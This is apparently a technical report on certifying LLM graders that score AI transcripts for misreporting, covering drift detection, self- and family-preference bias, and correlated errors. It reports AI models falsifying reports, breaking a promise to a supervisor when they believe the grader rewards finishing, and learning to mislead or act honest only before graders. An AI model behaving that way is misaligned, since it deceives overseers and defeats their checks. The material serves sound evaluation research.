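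The test is too small to rank the models. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, these results give no evidence that a lead on general tests carries over to this task, so a laboratory should not waive a retest just because the new version is more capable.

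### Telling a changed grader from a changed target model

If the share of transcripts flagged for misreporting rises from 5% to 8% over a few weeks, the target model may have become less honest, or the grader may have become more severe. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with human-scored anchors. The anchors and their human scores stay the same even when the target model changes, so if the grader's scores on them move, the grader has changed.

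Li's method has the grader score one anchor for every five ordinary items. It then tracks a quantity that works like the winnings from a series of bets that the grader has changed:

**W = (1 + λ<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub>)(1 + λ<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub>) … (1 + λ<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>)**

For each anchor, *d* is the difference between the grader's current gap from the human score and its average gap at the start. The stake λ is set before the anchor is scored. If the grader has not changed, each factor is 1 on average, and W has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Li tracks ten values of W, two for each of five qualities (one for each direction of change), and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

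If a real change increases W by 5% per anchor, W passes 100 after 95 anchors, since 1.05<sup>95</sup> is about 103. At one anchor for every five ordinary items, that takes 475 ordinary items.

The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of getting at least one grows as the test is repeated.

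Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items built from two public data sets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. The grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay was about 500 items. With 50 anchors, scored once per 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

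A changed grader also affects the scores of ordinary items, so the alarm for a worse target model may go off before the alarm for the grader. Li therefore waits for another 300 items before attributing the change to the target model. When a stricter prompt made the grader more severe, Li's rule correctly traced the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. If both the grader and the target model have changed, the rule detects only the grader's change, so the laboratory has to check the target model again once it has a certified grader.

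An unchanged grader may make different errors on a new kind of transcript, as the grader in the earlier example did when a new model worded its misreports more subtly. Stable anchor scores therefore do not prove that the target model is responsible for a change in scores. Human double-scoring of current transcripts can detect the grader's new errors, so a laboratory needs it as well as anchors.

### A procedure for renewing the certificate

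The following procedure is for a laboratory that scores 1,000 transcripts a month for misreporting, on the scale of 0, 1 and 2.

1. **Pin the version.** The laboratory requests a dated snapshot, or runs an open-weight model itself. It stores every transcript in full, because it may have to score all of them again.
2. **Build the anchor set.** It collects 90 human-scored transcripts, 30 with each code, and keeps them separate from the gold set. Equal numbers make a loss of resolution easy to see. In ordinary use, almost every transcript may correctly get a 0, but on this set no code should account for more than half.
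3. **Schedule the anchors.** The certified grader scores them several times at the start to set a baseline. It scores them again before and after each monthly batch, which makes 24 checks and 2,160 extra calls a year.
4. **Retest fully when something changes.** A new snapshot, a significant shift on the anchors, more than half of the anchors with one code, a rise in unusable output or poor agreement in double-scoring should each suspend the certificate until the grader passes on the gold set again.
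5. **Rescore before comparing.** The new version scores all old transcripts that the laboratory wants to compare with new ones.

The number of anchors determines how small a shift the checks can detect. For a single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²**

Here δ is the average shift and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the old and new codes. If the codes differ by one point on about a quarter of the anchors, *s* is roughly 0.5.

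With 24 checks a year, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 71%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each check should use a level of 0.05 / 24, or about 0.2%. The stricter level replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.08 and makes each check less sensitive.

| Anchors | Detectable shift, one check | Detectable shift, 24 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
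| 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Twenty anchors would detect a shift about as large as Sonnet 4.6's, but they are too few for a laboratory that needs to detect a shift of a tenth of a code.

Suppose the check before the July batch finds that 26 of the 90 anchors now score one code higher and none score lower. The average shift is 0.29, with a standard error of 0.05. That is about six standard errors, above the limit of 3.08. The laboratory does not score the July batch, even though the provider has announced no change and the snapshot's name is the same. The check after the June batch was normal, so the laboratory keeps the June scores. If that check had also shown the shift, the whole June batch would be suspect, because the change could have happened at any point in it.

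The laboratory then runs the grader on the gold set. It can reuse the old set if the transcripts have not leaked and nobody has adjusted the prompt to suit them. If the grader fails, the next attempt needs new gold-standard transcripts, and the scoring of the people who code them may have drifted since the first certification. The laboratory should therefore mix in some old anchor transcripts, without identifying them, and check that the scorers still give them the same codes as before.

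When a provider announces that it will retire a model version, the laboratory should score the anchors and the most recent batches with both the old version and its replacement before the old one becomes unavailable.

Rescoring is necessary even when both versions pass the test. Suppose the old version catches 88% of misreports and clears 99.5% of honest transcripts, while the new one catches 97% and clears 98.5%. Two target models each misreport in 5% of 2,000 transcripts. If the old version scores the first model and the new version scores the second, they flag 4.9% and 6.3% of transcripts respectively. The second model then appears to misreport almost 30% more often, although both are equally honest. If the new version scores both sets, it flags 6.3% of each.

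If the old transcripts are gone, the laboratory can correct each total using the sensitivity and specificity of the version that produced it. Here both corrected rates are 5%, but the correction adds uncertainty. Earlier human scores remain useful in either case. If people scored a random 100 of the first 2,000 transcripts, the laboratory can compare those scores with the new version's codes and correct the rescored total without further human scoring.

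## Testing whether the grader is independent of the models it scores

An ADOS-2 examiner is not related to the child, and nobody has trained the child to please examiners. A laboratory cannot assume either of these things about an LLM grader and its target models. Independence can fail in four ways:

- **Self-preference:** the grader scores its own output, and scores it more favourably than the behaviour warrants.
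- **Family preference:** the grader does the same for other models from its own developer or lineage.
- **Correlated errors:** the grader and the target model learned from similar data, so the grader overlooks the mistakes that the target model tends to make.
- **Training on grader scores:** the developer trained the target model on scores from similar graders, so the target model may have learned what such graders reward.

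### How high agreement can hide a biased grader

Suppose a laboratory tests a grader on 400 transcripts, 100 from models in the grader's own family and 300 from other models. Human scorers find misreports in 20% of each group. The grader raises no false alarms, but it misses half of the misreports from its own family and a tenth of those from other models.

| | Own family | Other families | All |
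|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Misreports found by humans | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Misreports flagged by the grader | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Reported rate of misreporting | 10% | 18% | 16% |

The grader agrees with the humans on 384 of the 400 transcripts (96%), with a kappa of 0.86. Despite this high agreement, it finds misreporting in 10% of transcripts from its own model family and 18% of those from other families, although the true rate is the same for both. Dividing both rates by the grader's overall sensitivity of 80% gives 12.5% and 22.5%, which widens the false gap from 8 to 10 percentage points.

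A separate requirement for sensitivity offers some protection, since 64 out of 80 is too few to show a sensitivity above 80%. The protection is weak when the gold set contains few transcripts from the grader's own family. If only ten of 100 misreports come from that family, a grader that catches five of those and 84 of the other 90 still passes, with a total of 89 when it needs 88.

### Measuring preference for the grader's own family

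Scoring against a written rubric does not prevent the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 LLMs grade each other's output on yes/no criteria. To know the correct answers, they used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

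**R = false passes on the grader's own failures / false passes on unrelated models' failures**

Both terms are rates. If a grader wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures, R is 1.5.

On the code tests, most graders had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio can be this large even if GPT-5 passed only a minority of its own failures, as long as it passed very few of other models' failures. On the instruction-following tests, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. Results for other models in the same family were similar.

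Pombal and colleagues also used a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, where self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise a model for meeting them were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria that reward it. The misreporting item is a penalising criterion. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harsher on its own answers than on others'. The reference for this benchmark was a majority vote of five LLMs, so any error that most of them shared counted as correct.

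*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how graders rank the same medical answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, graders ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did (95% interval 1.23 to 1.31). This average includes each grader's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot separate family preference from self-preference. Removing the rubric hardly changed self-preference, which was 1.22 positions with the rubric and 1.26 without it.

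A laboratory's choice of which scores to compare matters. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers.

The obvious measure asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. But if Qwen writes the best answers, a fair Qwen judge will support Qwen more. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers the same and change the judge:

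**lift = support for family *f* from its own judge − average support for *f* from the other judges**

The table shows support as a share of the available votes, counting ties and reversed verdicts as half. The last column shows the obvious measure, partly calculated from the published figures.

| Family | Own judge | Other three judges | Lift | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for others |
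|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

With the answers held constant, Qwen and Yi have the same lift. On the obvious measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, but Yi looks fair because its weaker answers mask its judge's bias towards its own family.

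Awuni and colleagues checked whether the judges favoured their own families' outputs because those outputs were better. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 comparisons, and 248 of these could be matched to judgements from all four families. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model did not reduce the family effect. The annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

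Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. However, good writing might be both more predictable to a judge and rated higher, so the reduction does not establish that familiarity causes the preference.

The judges also had a severe position bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55% of verdicts, and 79% of Gemma's. Each reversed verdict counted as a tie, which probably made the measured family preference smaller. The models were older and smaller than the graders that laboratories now use, so the size of the lift may not generalise to current graders, though the method can be used on them with one change.

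### Estimating the bias with a regression

A grader that scores one transcript at a time can be lenient to every model, unlike a judge that has to choose between two answers. If the grader flags fewer of its own family's transcripts than other graders do, it may be lenient in general. The laboratory therefore has to check whether the grader is more lenient to its own family than to other models.

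The regression method from AISI does this. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as the result of an underlying value, φ:

**φ = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>(grader) + β<sub>2</sub>(target) + β<sub>3</sub>(grader, target)**

β<sub>0</sub> is the baseline. β<sub>1</sub> is the grader's general tendency to score high or low, and β<sub>2</sub> is the target model's tendency to receive high or low scores from everyone. β<sub>3</sub> is what remains for a particular grader on a particular target model. Family preference appears in β<sub>3</sub>. The model also estimates cut-offs that divide φ into the codes on the scale, so an item with codes 0, 1 and 2 has two cut-offs.

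In the example with 400 transcripts, the humans are one rater and the LLM is the other. The regression works with odds, the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag.

| Target models | Human odds of a flag | Grader's odds of a flag | Grader's odds divided by human odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other families | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Own family | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The grader is slightly lenient to other model families, with a ratio of 0.88. For its own family the ratio is 0.44, so the odds of a flag are about half what they would be if the grader were equally lenient to all families.

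The laboratory's regression has to account for the human and the LLM having scored the same transcripts. If it treats their scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for that halving runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, which includes 1, the value for no bias. Comparing the grader's misses directly is much more informative. The grader caught 50% of its own family's misreports (95% interval 30% to 70%) and 90% of the others (80% to 95%). Adding a term for each transcript would let the regression use the same information.

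The regression is most useful when several things vary at once. If a grader favours long reports and models from its own family write long reports, the laboratory can add length as a term and see how much family preference remains. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each term. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it only on simulated scores, in which they knew that each of two graders favoured its own family. Even there, the ranges for one grader's treatment of the two target models overlapped, and the researchers say a firm conclusion would need more data.

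Without human scores, the regression can show that two LLM graders from different developers treat two target models differently, but it cannot show which grader is wrong.

### How much self-preference is ordinary error

A grader may pass its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. If it could not solve the problem when it wrote the answer, it may not recognise a correct solution when it grades. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), this explanation accounts for most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies.

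Their test needs a control. Suppose a judge got a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. It gives its own answer a 45% chance of being better. The researchers replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, and the judge gives this one a 40% chance. Only the difference of 5 points counts as self-preference:

**self-preference = average of [ s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer) ]**

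Here *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same better one.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, ordinary error accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows how much the judges differed.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
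|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54% | 20 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 31% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65% | 23 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 points |

The 89.6% figure does not apply to every grader. Some of the larger models kept a substantial preference, although Qwen's result in mathematics comes from only 20 problems. For the subjective tasks, other LLMs decided which answer was better.

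A laboratory can build a similar control for AI behaviour by inserting the same false claim, such as having run all 40 tests, into honest final reports from the grader's model family and from other families. The reports cover the same tasks and have the same test results. If the grader misses the false claim more often in its own family's reports, differences between the false claims cannot be the reason. The surrounding text still differs, so the cause might be the family's style rather than anything specific to authorship.

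The control explains why a grader errs, but the errors themselves matter more for a certificate. Suppose a grader has no preference for its own model family and misses only misreports that are hard to detect. If most of its family's misreports are hard to detect, the grader will still report too low a misreport rate for that family. The laboratory can attribute this to ordinary error, but it cannot use the same error rates for every target model.

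### The effect of "self" and "other" labels

A grader can score the same content differently when told who produced it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten LLMs each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same LLMs then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

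Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores and controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges.

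The second experiment used 400 pairs in which a judge had given its own selection and another model's selection nearly equal scores. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The true source made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, the judge's real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91.

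All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own, but the labels did not affect every judge in the same way. Compared with their unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left the rest nearly unchanged, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller in a second test with research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Transcripts of AI behaviour may contain such labels by accident, for example when the system prompt or the target model's replies include the model's name. A log format that only one developer uses could have a similar effect, though Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels.

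A laboratory can test its own grader by having it score the same transcripts labelled with the correct developer's name, with a false one and with none. The test needs no new human scores, because any systematic difference between the three sets of scores is an error.

### Errors that models from different developers share

Choosing a grader from another developer avoids family preference, but the grader and the model it scores may still make the same mistakes, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train on output from other companies' models. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, test for this by examining questions that two models both get wrong.

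Two models will often fail together on hard questions even if they are independent, so the test first estimates each model's chance of failing at a given level of difficulty. It then calculates:

**dependence = average over questions of a × (Y<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>)**

The product Y<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>2</sub> is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. The two *p*s are their estimated chances of failing, and *a* gives easy questions more weight. If each model fails 10% of the questions at some level of difficulty, independent models should fail together on 1%. If they fail together on 5%, the excess is 4 percentage points. A second measure tests whether the models also choose the same wrong option more often than its popularity would predict.

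Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 LLMs from six families, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They found significant dependence within and between families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had three LLMs judge answers to a different set of questions. The more a judge's errors resembled a target model's, the less its approval of that model's answers could be trusted. The rank correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on these questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a separate mathematics test.

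These correlations may overstate the effect of shared errors. The researchers measured the share of judge-approved answers that were correct, which also depends on how good the target model is. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Then 95% of the approved answers will be correct if the target model is right 80% of the time, but only 82% if it is right half the time. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so part of the association could come from weaker target models.

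Human scores can also reveal shared preferences that agreement among LLM graders would hide. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 LLMs answered questionnaires about their own behaviour. Three LLM judges and 151 people then rated the models' responses to ordinary requests. No LLM judge rated models from its own provider.

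The models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness (adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges may therefore share the target models' idea of what a helpful assistant looks like, which people apply less. A laboratory that checked its grader only against models' self-descriptions would have found encouraging agreement.

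The evidence is weak. The difference appeared on only one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 before correcting for the five tests. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses, so their averages were also noisier, but correcting for unreliable measurement raises the human correlation only to 0.26. Humans and judges agreed fairly well, at 0.59. The pattern, which Contreras calls suggestive, is a reason to test graders for shared tastes but does not prove that they have them.

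### Why several graders are not several independent raters

Shared errors also limit what a laboratory gains from a panel of graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people on each item. The adjustment for several codes from one transcript also applies to several graders of one item, where *r* is the average correlation between two graders' errors.

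On the main data set, *r* was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three data sets.

The majority vote of the nine graders was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader was correct on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong 9% of the time.

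Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since people often disagree about such sentences. But the effective number was also only 2.0 when the graders picked the better of two answers. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Kuai and colleagues tried giving less weight to graders whose errors resembled those of the target model or the other graders. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. Weighting the graders only by their accuracy reached 88.1%, so almost all the improvement came from giving more weight to the more accurate graders.

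A panel of graders from one model family can even make a comparison less fair than a single grader would. Suppose three graders each catch 50% of their own family's misreports and 90% of other models', and their errors are independent. A majority vote catches 97% of the other models' misreports but still 50% of the family's own, so the gap in sensitivity grows from 40 points to 47. If the graders' errors were correlated, the vote would improve detection less for other models and still not improve it for their own family.

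Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five LLMs from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable choice of grader, but the laboratory should certify it as a single grader and not treat agreement among its members as a substitute for the human scores.

### Target models trained on grader scores

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what the developer wants, or what it believes the grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

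Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model sides with its grader by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If the copies then act differently, each in line with what it believes the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader over OpenAI's leadership.

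The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
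|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar change. The researchers also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations and four saved versions. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was uncertain on some individual evaluations.

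The study shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes a grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training. It does not show that o3 had learned to seek high scores from graders of honesty or sycophancy, because the grader in the invented documents scored code and completed tasks. The versions of o3 tested were also not the released model.

A grader's certified sensitivity may not hold for a model trained on scores from a similar grader, because the model may learn to write reports that mislead graders. Suppose a model misreports in 20% of transcripts, and a certified grader with 90% sensitivity flags 18%. The developer then trains the model on scores from a similar grader. The certified grader now flags 5% of transcripts, but humans find misreports in 15%. The grader's sensitivity on this model has fallen to 33%, and most of the apparent improvement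 in the model is false. Human scoring of new transcripts would reveal both the lower sensitivity and the true rate of misreporting.

The target model may also become more honest only when it believes a grader is present. A perfect grader and human scorers would then both correctly report a low rate of misreports in its transcripts, but it would be a mistake to treat those transcripts as typical of ordinary use. Certifying the grader cannot reveal this problem, just as an examiner who codes perfectly cannot correct for a session that gave the child no reason to point. The people running the evaluation have to address it, for example by comparing test transcripts with transcripts from real use or by changing the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

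A developer should not evaluate a model with the grader that trained it. A different grader is better, but it may reward many of the same features, so the developer should also have humans score a sample of the model's outputs from before and after training. The certificate should list any known use of the grader, or of closely related models, in training the target models.

### Remedies and their limits

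**Error rates for each target family.** The laboratory should require the grader to pass separately on every family it will score, including its own. The 400-transcript example contained enough misreports to distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from one of 90%. Smaller differences require far more misreports, about 200 in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing 80% from 90%. It may also be unclear which models are related. Pombal and colleagues point out that models from different developers can be related through shared training data or because one learned from another's output.

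Using a grader from another developer works well when all the target models come from one company. When a laboratory compares several companies' models, any leading grader will probably be related to one of them. The laboratory could exclude each grader from scoring its own family, as Contreras did, but different graders would then score different target models, and differences in the graders' severity could look like differences in the models' behaviour. It is better to have graders from at least two developers score every transcript and to publish their results separately. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel in which one judge was related to one of the two models reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

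Removing model names from transcripts is easy and stops explicit labels from influencing the grader. It does not remove family preference, since graders in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured their own model family without seeing names. Having another LLM rewrite the transcripts in a neutral style might hide more, but it is risky when the grader is scoring misreporting, because changing "I ran the tests" to "the tests pass" could create a misreport or remove one. The laboratory should edit only names and other identifying details, and give human scorers the same edited version.

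People should score the transcripts that could change an important conclusion, such as a developer's claim, based on its own grader's scores, that its model is more honest than a competitor's. Transcripts on which graders from different developers disagree are a good place to start. People also need to score a random sample of the transcripts on which the graders agree, because all the graders may overlook the same misreport.

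The sample should include transcripts that the grader did not flag. In the 400-transcript example, all of the grader's flags were correct, so reviewing only the flagged transcripts would reveal no errors. The 90 unflagged transcripts from the grader's own model family contain ten misreports, and human scorers who reviewed a random half of those transcripts would find about five. A random half of the 246 unflagged transcripts from other families would contain about three misreports.

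If a laboratory cannot collect enough misreports from the grader's own model family, it can still certify the grader for other developers' models. It should then have people score the grader's own family, or use another developer's grader that has been certified for that family.
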